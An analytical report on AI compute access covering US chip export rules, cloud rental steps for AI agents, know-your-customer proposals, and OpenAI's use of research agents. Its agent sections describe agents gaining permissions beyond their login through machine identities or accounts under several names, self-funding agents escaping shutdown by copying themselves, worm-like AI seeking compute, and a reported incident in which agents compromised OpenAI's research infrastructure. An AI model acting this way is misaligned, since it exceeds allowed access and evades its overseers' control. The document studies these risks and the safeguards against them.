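A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a license for the same chips. BIS may add countries to the list and threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

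### How much computing power is exempt

US export rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP). The calculation takes the highest number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the number of bits in each number it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The formula includes bit length because most accelerators work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. It can do twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so the result is the same. Where different formats give different results, the rule uses the highest.

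The number of chips needed to reach the threshold is 12,000,000 divided by the TPP of one chip. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds and the hourly rental prices from the previous section.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Rent for all of them, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 | $3,200 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | $2,100 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 760 | $2,700 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 | $3,200 |

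The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because TPP does not count memory. A Chinese company that mainly runs finished models can therefore get more from the same allowance by choosing H200s.

An allowance of 760 H100s is enough for a good deal of AI research. At the speeds assumed earlier, that many chips could train the 70-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in 16 days, or run 47 of the small sixteen-chip experiments at once, which comes to roughly 600 a day. Renting them for a year would cost about $18 million.

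A cluster of 760 H100s is too small to train the largest models. It would take just over a year to complete a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The US threshold therefore allows an improvement loop built on small experiments, but makes it harder for the developer to check whether its best ideas still work in a very large model.

TPP measures computing capacity, not how long a customer uses it. A company that runs 700 H100s all year uses 6.1 million chip-hours and stays under the threshold, while one that rents 1,000 for a single day uses only 24,000 chip-hours but exceeds it. The rule therefore favors continuous access to a modest cluster over short rentals of a large one.

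The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked data centers," which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Otherwise an operator could avoid the threshold by dividing one large cluster among several buildings. Unconnected data centers appear to count separately, so a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers without any of them needing a license. Ten separate clusters would be poorly suited to training one large model but would work well for running thousands of independent experiments.

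It is also unclear whether to add together the computing power rented by several Chinese customers in one building. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in others. If three unrelated Chinese firms each rent 300 H100s from the same data center, none exceeds the threshold alone, but together they do. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on both the threshold and the counting method. It also suggests that operators consider keeping Chinese customers' machines separate from everyone else's.

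Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exemption in the abandoned Diffusion Rule for sales of up to 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. The new threshold of 760 H100s is less than half of that, but it limits rented capacity rather than yearly purchases. A buyer could have added another 1,700 chips each year, while a renter under the new rule stays at 760.

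### Data centers inside the United States

The rule does not restrict data centers in the United States from renting chips to Chinese companies. The license requirement applies when a chip is exported or transferred within a foreign country, and neither happens when a chip stays in Virginia. BIS's 2009 position still applies to these rentals. A law like the Remote Access Security Act could give the government power over them, since it would control remote access itself.

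About 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centers in the United States, according to a December report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, summarized in Rogelberg (2026), *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*. The report attributes most of that share to ByteDance and projects that the company will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026. If those chips are counted as B200s, the total is 180 times the threshold for data centers abroad.

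The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 10,000 to 200,000 chips. Rogelberg also cites a SemiAnalysis report that puts Chinese spending on computing in US data centers in the tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At $9.52 an hour each, 60,000 B200s would cost about $5 billion a year and 200,000 about $17 billion, so the SemiAnalysis figure must include more than one year's rent for ByteDance's chips, such as other customers, longer contracts or construction.

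If the middle estimate for ByteDance and the 13 percent share are both right, Chinese companies have remote access to at least 460,000 Blackwell chips worldwide, which are about as fast as a million H100s. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China. Both estimates are rough and they are a year apart, but they suggest that renting now gives Chinese developers computing power on a similar scale to smuggling.

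Chinese companies had little reason to prefer American data centers while they could rent freely in Malaysia. Rogelberg cites Carnegie as saying they probably avoided the United States because the US government can gather intelligence more easily inside its own borders. Some of ByteDance's American capacity may not serve Chinese AI development, since ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent of TikTok's US business. Now that large rentals abroad need a license, American data centers are the easiest legal source of a large cluster, and their share may grow.

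Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the December report, expects the new licenses for Southeast Asia to push smuggling networks toward Japan, Taiwan and Europe. BIS can respond by adding countries to its list, but legitimate buyers in those countries would then face more paperwork.

### The dispute over controlling rental

The argument for controlling rental is that developers can train models on chips they do not own, so any good reason to keep B200s out of China also applies to a Chinese company that uses them remotely. Huang himself told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that there was "largely no difference" between remote use and physical possession. BIS (2026) says the rule brings the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on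 competition with China, welcomed the rule as a way to close a loophole that China had used for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

Supporters of controls also worry that the government does not know how much computing power Chinese companies rent. CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (June 2026) notes that cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or report on them to the government. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could already be raising China's AI compute by more than 60 percent, though that figure depends on an assumed market share. The December estimate for ByteDance implies a much smaller contribution from data centers in the US. Its 60,000 B200s are equivalent to about 136,000 H100s, or 7 percent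 of the roughly two million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI's figures imply China had at the end of 2025.

Opponents of tighter controls argue that rental keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Huang told the senators that remote access was a "feature" of the earlier policy rather than a loophole. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips pays for American products, builds its software around them and has less reason to buy from Huawei. The United States can also cut off access to a rented chip, which it cannot do once a chip has been shipped to China.

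This leverage has limits. Cutting off a customer stops its next experiment, but the customer keeps any weights it has already downloaded. Companies in third countries also run much of the rental business, so the US government would have to persuade or punish those providers to cut off their customers. The US has the most leverage when Chinese companies rent from American providers in the United States, but Chinese companies seem least willing to rent there.

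Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen the incentives behind China's AI effort, because scarcity gives Chinese companies and officials more reason to develop their own capabilities. Supporters of controls can reply that China already has a policy of technological self-reliance and would pursue it anyway. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far US policy changes the pace of China's own chipmaking.

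*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2 research note from Rhodium Group, compares the compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies under two policies. In one, the US government makes deals with Beijing and directs Chinese renters to large American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 under each policy.

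| US policy | If China's chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given rate of Chinese chip production, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. But if strict enforcement is what makes Chinese production grow quickly, the US advantage in 2030 would be 5 times under either deals or enforcement, so the policy would gain nothing by then. The benefit would come earlier, with Rhodium Group estimating that enforcement would double the US advantage in 2027, from 6 times to 12. The strict policy also includes much more than the November rule, so the rule alone would have a smaller effect.

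Rhodium Group connects the dispute over chip controls to self-improvement. Anthropic and others who favor strict controls think the United States has a limited period in which to use its lead in compute, before AI systems can build their successors without people. If a few months' lead at that point becomes permanent, a large compute advantage in 2027 is worth a great deal even if it disappears by 2030. Huang and others who oppose tighter controls see AI-assisted research as a normal step in a gradual process. On that view, a temporary lead is worth less than years of sales.

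Some supporters of controls also want American developers to slow down for safety, but argue that the United States can do so only if China slows down too. On this view, a rental limit would help keep Chinese developers from using an American slowdown to catch up. Rhodium Group expects a mixture of the two policies, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House.

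### The position of AI agents

The rule applies to the company behind an account, whether a person or an AI agent uses the account. In its summary of the rule and the background section, BIS describes customers as companies and other entities with a headquarters or a parent, and mentions AI models only as something the computing power can train or run. An agent has no headquarters, so the license test depends on the company that operates it.

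A Chinese company's agent that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia triggers the new control on Chinese customers, just as an employee placing the order would, but an American company's agent can rent the same machines through the company's account without triggering it. The origin of the model does not matter, so a Brazilian company that runs its agents on an open-weight Chinese model still counts as Brazilian.

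The rule also does not require a person to approve each job an agent runs. A Chinese company renting 700 H100s could let an agent run experiments on them day and night without a license. Above the threshold, the license covers the supply of computing power to the company, and the company can decide how much to delegate to its agents.

The test works only if the provider knows who its customer is. If an agent opened an account with a stolen company identity, the data center could end up checking the headquarters of a business that had never ordered anything. Preventing that depends on the identity checks cloud providers run before renting out a machine.

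## What it takes to rent machines from a public cloud

To rent accelerators from Amazon or Google, a customer needs an account, a payment method, a quota and an available machine. Software can fill in most of the forms, but the provider wants a person or company it can bill and hold to a contract. An AI agent therefore usually rents these machines through an account its operator already has.

### From sign-up to a running machine

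Suppose a new customer wants to rent sixteen H100s, or two servers. Amazon asks for an email address, a postal address, a phone number and a payment card, and checks the phone number with a code. Google asks for a billing account tied to the payment profile of an individual or a business. An AI agent that controlled an inbox, a phone line and a card could complete these steps, but a person or company would have had to supply the card.

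The customer then accepts a contract. Anyone who accepts Amazon's customer agreement confirms that they can lawfully enter into contracts and, if they act for a company, that they have authority to bind it. An AI agent cannot be the contracting party, even if it is the one that clicks to accept. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that legal systems do not recognize AI software as an independent legal actor and usually hold its developers, deployers or operators liable. The agent's click can still bind its operator, because nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a contract for the person or company using it even if no human reviewed the deal.

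A new account generally cannot start an H100 machine right away, because its quota for that class of machine is zero. Amazon counts this quota in virtual processors. A server with eight H100s has 192 virtual processors, so running two servers requires a quota of 384 in the chosen region. Google sets a quota for each accelerator model in each region and another for the total across all regions. It does not let free-trial customers use GPUs.

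The customer can ask for a higher quota on a web page or through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests directly. Automatic systems approve many small increases. Amazon passes larger requests to its support staff, who may approve them, refuse them or grant part of the increase. An agent could write the request and the explanation, but the provider decides. Very large orders rarely go through this process. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), customers spending tens of millions of dollars usually negotiate with a sales team.

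A quota does not guarantee that machines will be available, which mattered a great deal in the 2026 shortage. Amazon lets customers reserve machines by prepaying for a block of time, which can start up to eight weeks ahead and last up to about six months. Software with permission to buy can reserve a block through the API. At $5.97 per chip-hour, two weeks on sixteen H100s would cost about $32,000.

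Starting the machine then takes one command. The customer's administrator decides beforehand which commands the agent can run with its login. If these include starting machines, the agent can do so at any time without asking anyone.

The provider can also cut off access to the machines. Amazon's agreement allows the company to suspend a customer who fails to pay, breaks the rules, appears fraudulent or creates a security risk, and the customer still owes any charges that build up during the suspension. Software can detect the suspension and draft a reply, but somebody has to pay the bill or take responsibility for what the account did.

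| Step | Agent with no operator behind it | Agent with a login to its operator's account |
|---|---|---|
| Open an account | Needs someone else's card | Can use the existing account |
| Accept the contract | Cannot be a party | Works under the operator's contract |
| Raise the quota | Can ask, but the provider decides | Can ask if permitted, but the provider decides |
| Buy a prepaid block | Can buy if the card covers it | Can buy if permitted |
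| Sign a multi-year contract | Cannot sign | People on both sides sign |
| Start machines | Can start them within the quota | Can start them within the quota and its permissions |
| End a suspension | Has no legal standing to contest it | The operator pays or explains |

The right-hand column describes most agents in use. Their access depends on a quota set by the provider and permissions set by the operator.

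### Machines with more permissions than the task needs

A cloud machine can have its own identity, separate from the login that started it. Programs on the machine can use that identity's permissions, for example to read a database or start more machines. An agent whose login has few permissions could therefore start a machine whose identity has more, and use that machine to do things its own login doesn't allow.

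Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that permission to launch a machine on Amazon's cloud does not include permission to attach a particular identity to it, and that Google has a similar rule. Zhu and Wang look for a safeguard that would work across providers and also cover other things an agent might acquire, such as passwords, hosted services and other agents.

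In the paper's main example, a task is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated machine that can only read data. Checks on the purchase find nothing wrong, since the price is correct, the payment goes through and the seller delivers. But the machine comes with an administrator's credential and can act on outside networks. Zhu and Wang prove that a monitor with access only to purchase records can't reliably detect this, because two purchases with identical records can grant different powers.

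Spending limits can also fail to account for what an agent has accumulated. If a task allows one worker machine, an agent could sign up for four free ones under four names without spending anything. It could also buy a credential, get a refund and buy another. The refund would restore the budget, but the first credential might still work.

Zhu and Wang's remedy puts a program called a broker between the agent and the provider. For a cloud machine, it would work like this:

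1. The agent proposes a purchase, and the broker checks it against the task's limits and sets aside the money.
2. The broker places the order. The new machine stays switched off or cut off from the network, so the agent can't use it yet.
3. The broker asks the provider for the machine's actual settings, including its identity, network access and storage.
4. It compares those settings with the task's limits, counting everything the agent already holds.
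5. If the machine passes, the broker gives the agent a reference to it but keeps the underlying credentials, and it checks each protected action again when the agent attempts it.

If the broker can neither determine a setting that matters nor put a safe upper bound on it, the machine stays in quarantine. Counting everything together lets an operator set rules about combinations. For a given task, the operator might allow an agent to read sensitive data or publish on the internet, but not both.

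In the main test, the system handled 60 simulated acquisitions of five kinds, from API allowances to child agents. It accepted all 20 harmless ones and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Six simpler checks, such as looking only at the price, accepted all 60. Zhu and Wang designed every case to pass those simpler checks, so the comparison shows that such checks can miss unsafe acquisitions but doesn't measure how often real systems fail.

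A second test used components from two real agent programs, Codex and Gemini CLI, and started containers (isolated software environments) on a local computer. Both harmless runs finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized start. A complete simulated case took a median of about two milliseconds, excluding storage, network and provider delays, so the checking itself takes little time.

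None of the tests involved a real cloud account, a real payment or a model choosing its own actions. The method works only if every purchase and every protected action goes through the broker. The tested design excludes general command-line and direct network access, which coding agents commonly use. An operator would have to remove that access or route it through the broker, which is probably harder than installing the broker.

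### Runaway spending

By default, a budget set in Amazon's or Google's cloud sends a warning but leaves the machines running. Amazon updates the budget figures up to three times a day, typically eight to twelve hours apart. An agent that started 64 H100s by mistake at $3.53 an hour each would spend about $2,700 in twelve hours.

Customers can set Amazon's budget system to stop machines or restrict a login's permissions automatically, and a Google customer can write a short program that automatically cuts off billing, at the risk of losing data. The quota is a cruder limit, but it acts immediately. An account with a quota for two servers can't run 64 H100s, even if the agent orders them.

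Agents can overspend without anyone intending harm. Qu and colleagues list failed attempts and retries as a separate operating cost, and describe agent frameworks such as OpenClaw as extremely token-intensive. They also note a lack of comprehensive benchmarks that measure an agent's revenue and costs together. An agent can therefore score well on a task while spending more than the work is worth.

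Retries can also produce duplicate machines. If a provider is slow to confirm an order, an agent may assume the order failed, place it again, and pay for both. Zhu and Wang's broker gives every retry the same order key so the provider can recognize it. They simulated crashes at 15 points in the process and 32 sequences of retries and delays, and no order produced more than one usable resource. Both papers examine how overspending happens but don't measure how common or costly it is.

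### Agents that pay their own way

An agent can't open an ordinary bank account in its own name, but it can hold a cryptocurrency wallet, because whoever has the wallet's cryptographic key controls the money. Qu and colleagues name several services that accept such payments or let software start them, but none makes the agent a legal customer.

| Service | What an agent can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
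| AP2, Google's agent payment protocol | Make purchases under signed authorizations | A valid payment does not establish what powers the purchase carries |
| x402, a protocol for payments over the web | Pay a website for each request | The seller has to support it |
| OpenRouter and AI/ML API | Buy answers from AI models with cryptocurrency | The agent gets the answers, without a machine on which to train weights |
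| Clouds that accept cryptocurrency | Rent computing and storage | The provider can still close the account or stop the machine |

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that can keep itself running without a human sponsor. To pay its own way, it must expect to earn at least as much as it spends:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + cloud machines + transaction fees + retries

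They cite one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a reported operating cost of about $1 an hour for the model MiniMax M2.5 in some configurations. Running continuously at that rate would cost $168 a week, leaving $32. At $2.74 an hour each, the two H100s that Llama-2-70B needs would cost $921 a week, and the sixteen H100s for small experiments would cost about $7,400. An agent could thus earn enough to stay online but far too little to pay for research on its own successor.

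The evidence on whether agents can do paid work has changed quickly. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited a success rate of 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The index doesn't account for computing costs or the work of finding clients, so it can't show that an agent would make a profit. But the higher score greatly weakens the argument that agents couldn't support themselves because they can't do paid work.

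Even with money, the agent would still depend on its host. Qu and colleagues call this a choke point because whoever controls the machine or the account can shut the agent down. An agent could escape by copying itself to new machines faster than people remove the copies. They argue that central control by cloud companies and governments would then make such agents rarer but could not rule them out.

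That argument is more convincing for small machines than for large clusters. An agent might keep copies of its code and instructions on many cheap servers and buy model calls from any company that sells them. But training a large model requires a large connected cluster, and the few providers that have one know their big customers. If a provider stopped the run, the agent would have to find another cluster.

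### Proposals to identify cloud customers

Know-your-customer rules come from banking, where they help governments trace money laundering and terrorist financing. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require similar checks from companies that provide large amounts of compute. At the time, US cloud providers did not have to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI machines.

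Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would convert each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, into FLOP. Before a customer crossed a threshold, the provider would have to identify the company, its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it, check this against government registries, and ask what the computing was for. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, such as companies on the Entity List or those with unclear funding. Egan and Heim also suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off customers who reached it without completing the checks.

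The initial threshold would be roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Epoch AI estimates this at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching it would take nearly half a million of the small $80 experiments, or about two years on 760 H100s, the threshold in the November 2026 export rule. The scheme would therefore identify companies that train very large models, but might miss a modest improvement loop for a long time.

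In a footnote, Egan and Heim also describe an AI model that behaves like a computer worm, seeking more compute so that it can copy itself, and recommend that providers make sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity. This would obstruct an agent trying to open a large account by itself, but not one inside a company that had passed the check or one using machines without permission.

The US government had begun work on a broader rule before that proposal. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for checking the identity of foreign users of US cloud services. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces the order to the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers linked to Russia broke into government networks. Work on the rule stalled after industry objected, then resumed under President Biden with an added concern about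 AI.

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) published a draft rule that would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, phone number and IP addresses, and to identify the account's real owners. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, including the expected compute, the dates of the run and the customer's security practices. The department could have ordered a provider to close or refuse an account.

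A provider with a good enough program against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks. Joining a consortium that shares data on malicious activity while protecting privacy would have strengthened its application, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*. IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means renting out basic computing and storage.

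Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and Commerce aimed to finish the rule that year but did not. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training, though the identity checks rested on an earlier order of Trump's own. AGORA's policy database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025, still listed the draft as not finalized. CNAS noted that providers still had no such duty in June 2026.

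*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers should do much more than check identities. They would also protect models from theft, keep records of compute use, verify what customers report about their AI work, and restrict those who break the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. In one of the paper's examples of enforcement, a provider disables an AI system that spreads like a worm or that nobody can control.

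Providers could do some of this with data they already have. From billing records and basic hardware measurements, they can probably tell whether a job is training a model or running a finished one, and how much compute it uses. But a provider can't tell which data went into training, or whether the customer ran a required safety test, unless it sees the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that future hardware will let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

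### Privacy, cost and displacement

Critics object to how much the US government would learn about foreign companies. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron about risks to privacy and trade secrets, and thought the American plans could slow AI development outside the US. Egan and Heim reply that chip-hours and company ownership reveal nothing about a customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues add that their proposal concerns a few large companies, and that privacy laws such as Europe's protect individuals more strictly than companies. These replies defend the researchers' own proposals well, but they are weaker as a defense of the draft rule, which also covered foreign individuals and small businesses and called for details of AI training that go well beyond billing records.

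Providers would have to get some of those details from the customer. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (i2Coalition, 2024), from an industry group, argues that a customer's certification about its AI models should be enough to meet the provider's reporting duty. That would save providers work and limit how much they pry. But a dishonest customer could sign a false certification, so a regulator would still want the provider to check it against the compute the customer used.

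Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with financial-crime rules, which include identity checks. They expect such checks to burden compute providers much less, because a high threshold would affect few customers and the providers are large. Again, the draft rule was broader. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* describes audits, government approval of each provider's identification program, and significant civil and criminal penalties.

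The think tank ITIF also doubts that the spending would improve security much. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) warns that the work could divert staff from finding actual attacks. It cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that used valid accounts and stayed hidden for a long time. Checking new customers does little against someone who takes over an existing account. The record keeping that Heim and colleagues argue for would partly address this, since records help investigators work out afterward who used which machines.

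Customers can also avoid a threshold by dividing their work. People have split bank transactions to avoid a US rule on those above $10,000, and an AI developer could similarly spread its computing across several providers. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information, although US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. As with the export rule's threshold, dividing the work would suit small experiments better than one large training run.

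Strict rules in one country may also send customers to another. Egan and Heim accept that the United States could lose business if it acted alone. Like Heim and colleagues, they want other countries to adopt similar rules. American providers were in a strong position in 2024, when Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world market for rented infrastructure, according to Allison and Triolo. The 2026 shortage makes it even harder for customers to move, although moving would get easier as new capacity opened abroad.

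Allison and Triolo suggest that each developer report to its own government, and that governments then exchange selected information. US cloud companies would confirm that a report existed without routinely passing foreign customers' details to the US government. This addresses much of the objection to American power, but governments would have to agree on what to share and find a way to include China.

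Checks on outside customers also miss developers that run their own data centers. Heim and colleagues would count a company's internal computing too, so that it couldn't avoid the rules by not calling itself a customer. Without this rule, an AI agent working for one of these developers could use thousands of accelerators without any outside provider asking who was behind the request.

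## How OpenAI gives its research agents compute

The AI systems authorized to use the most computing power run inside the companies that develop them, on chips those companies already have. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, including compute for research, training and serving users.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, describes how the department used agents from January to August. A follow-up, *The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, adds figures for October. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern," a system that does well-defined research tasks for a human supervisor, including some that would take a skilled person several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

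### Compute for agents and compute for experiments

A research agent runs on accelerators, and the experiments it launches, such as training a small model to test an idea, need their own. OpenAI's spending figures cover only the cost of running the agents.

In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day. By October the median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), an account of the November report. OpenAI values this use at its API prices, the rates outside customers pay for the same models. Its own cost is probably lower, since list prices normally include a margin.

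Use varies widely within the department. In August, the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, about twelve times the median. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half* (Udinmwen, 2026, TechRadar) gives a figure of $23,000 a day for the top researchers in the November report, though that group may not match the top tenth in August. The table converts these amounts into H100s at the October rental price of $2.74 an hour.

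| Researcher | Report | Agent use per day | H100s the same money would rent for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | September | Over $600 | 9 |
| Median | November | $2,400 | 36 |
| 90th percentile | September | Over $7,000 | 106 |
| Top researchers | November | $23,000 | 350 |

OpenAI uses newer chips and doesn't pay list prices, so the last column gives only a rough sense of scale. The fourfold rise in the median over about two months reflects changes in both price and the number of tokens used. Token prices fell during 2026, which would make the dollar figures understate the growth in token use, but researchers may also have moved to more expensive models.

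An experiment can cost far more or less than the agent that runs it. Dividing October's median spending by the average of about 46 hours of agent time per researcher per day gives an agent cost of about $53 an hour, which is only a rough figure because it divides a median by an average. An agent that spends an hour preparing the small $80 experiment from the first section costs about two-thirds as much as the experiment. If it spends that hour preparing the $800,000 training run, the run costs about 15,000 times as much as the agent.

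OpenAI discloses much less about the experiments. According to the September report, the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that use of Codex, its coding agent, rose as well, but also that its available compute had grown a great deal. The measure counts a two-hour test and a two-week run as one experiment each, and it leaves out researchers who ran none. It doesn't measure how many chip-hours the agents' experiments used, or what share of all experiments an agent started.

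### How OpenAI counts its agents

OpenAI measures agent activity in eight-hour workdays. Until June, agents in the research department logged fewer total workdays than the humans did. In mid-August, the department ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. The Rundown AI describes this as an elevenfold increase, which implies a starting point of about half an agent-workday.

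An average of 5.7 workdays could mean nearly six agents running during office hours or about two running day and night, so it doesn't show how often agents run overnight. Agents that do run overnight make better use of continuous access to machines because they can start the next experiment when the last one finishes.

OpenAI also counts how many agents each researcher has running at once. In October, more than two-thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four. The count includes subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task, so a researcher can reach a peak of four by giving one instruction to one agent. A peak of four may also last only a few minutes.

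The growth began well before the summer. In a company-wide study of Codex, OpenAI found that median use in its research department, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. But OpenAI says the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, so the growth started from a low level.

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January, the agents used most of their tokens on code for research and infrastructure. By August, token use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total.

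### How often agents succeed without help

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents finished, without human help, 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent.

According to the September report, OpenAI measured success from January to July by having an AI agent read records of researchers' sessions, estimate how long a person would have needed for each task, and judge whether the work had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes and data points that covered fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention.

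Success also depends on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks in writing the code that serves finished models to users. Monitoring suits agents because the agent can compare the latest measurements with those of a healthy run, while serving code has to run fast and work with a large existing system.

Catching a fault early can also save a lot of compute. A stalled cluster of 1,024 H100s wastes about $2,800 an hour at $2.74 per chip-hour. An agent that notices the fault an hour sooner therefore saves more than the median researcher's agents cost in a day. An agent that misses one monitoring task in five still needs a backup, such as an automatic alarm or a person.

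These differences make the rise from 23 to 46 percent hard to interpret, because the mix of tasks changed between March and October. For example, if agents consistently succeeded at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of serving tasks, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the work to three-fifths while serving made up the rest, overall success would rise from 36 to 57 percent without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of its gain. Grouping tasks by length only partly solves this problem, because a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour coding task fall in the same group.

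### Who decides what runs

People at OpenAI set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Agents spend only a small share of their tokens on high-level planning, which is consistent with people making these decisions. An agent may write the code for an experiment, monitor the run and analyze the result, while a person chooses the research question and decides whether to use the idea in a large model.

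The September report doesn't set out the rules for individual jobs, such as how many chips an agent may use before it needs approval, so it is unclear how much compute OpenAI's agents can use on their own. A researcher who runs four or more agents at once is unlikely to check every command, so for small experiments researchers probably approve whole tasks rather than each step. Starting a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks is a decision to scale up, which OpenAI reserves for people.

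OpenAI's staff can also stop many jobs at once by shutting down a service those jobs share. On July 20, 2026, they closed the container service used for training after finding that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. They later reopened it with many more restrictions.

### What happened to the chips when OpenAI slowed down

The shutdown was part of a wider pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good scores. OpenAI paused this training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release while it tightened security and extended monitoring. Some other research resumed sooner under stricter controls. Between July 20 and August 6, OpenAI used most of the reinforcement-learning compute for Astra, its newest class of models, to test the new safety and security measures.

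On August 7, OpenAI added restrictions for Astra alone, after early evidence that it might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Researchers could now run Astra only in more secure environments. The next week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analyzed fell by a further 59.2 percent. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop.

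OpenAI gives no absolute numbers, but we can work out the proportions from these percentages. If Astra had 100 GPUs before August 7, it lost 59, and other models gained about 50. That was a 17.2 percent increase for the other models, so they started with about 293.

| GPUs allocated | Before the restrictions | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

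Astra's share of compute use fell from about a quarter to a tenth, but total use fell by only 2 percent. Researchers told OpenAI that they had found other uses for compute they could no longer devote to Astra. One week's figures are not enough to prove that the restrictions caused the whole shift, but OpenAI considers the pattern consistent with researchers moving work to other models.

A limit on one model can therefore slow work on that model while leaving the department's total computing almost unchanged. The effect on AI progress depends on what the other models are used for. Researchers could still use chips moved to an older model to test training methods that they later apply to Astra. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should also consider how developers use the compute that new controls free up.

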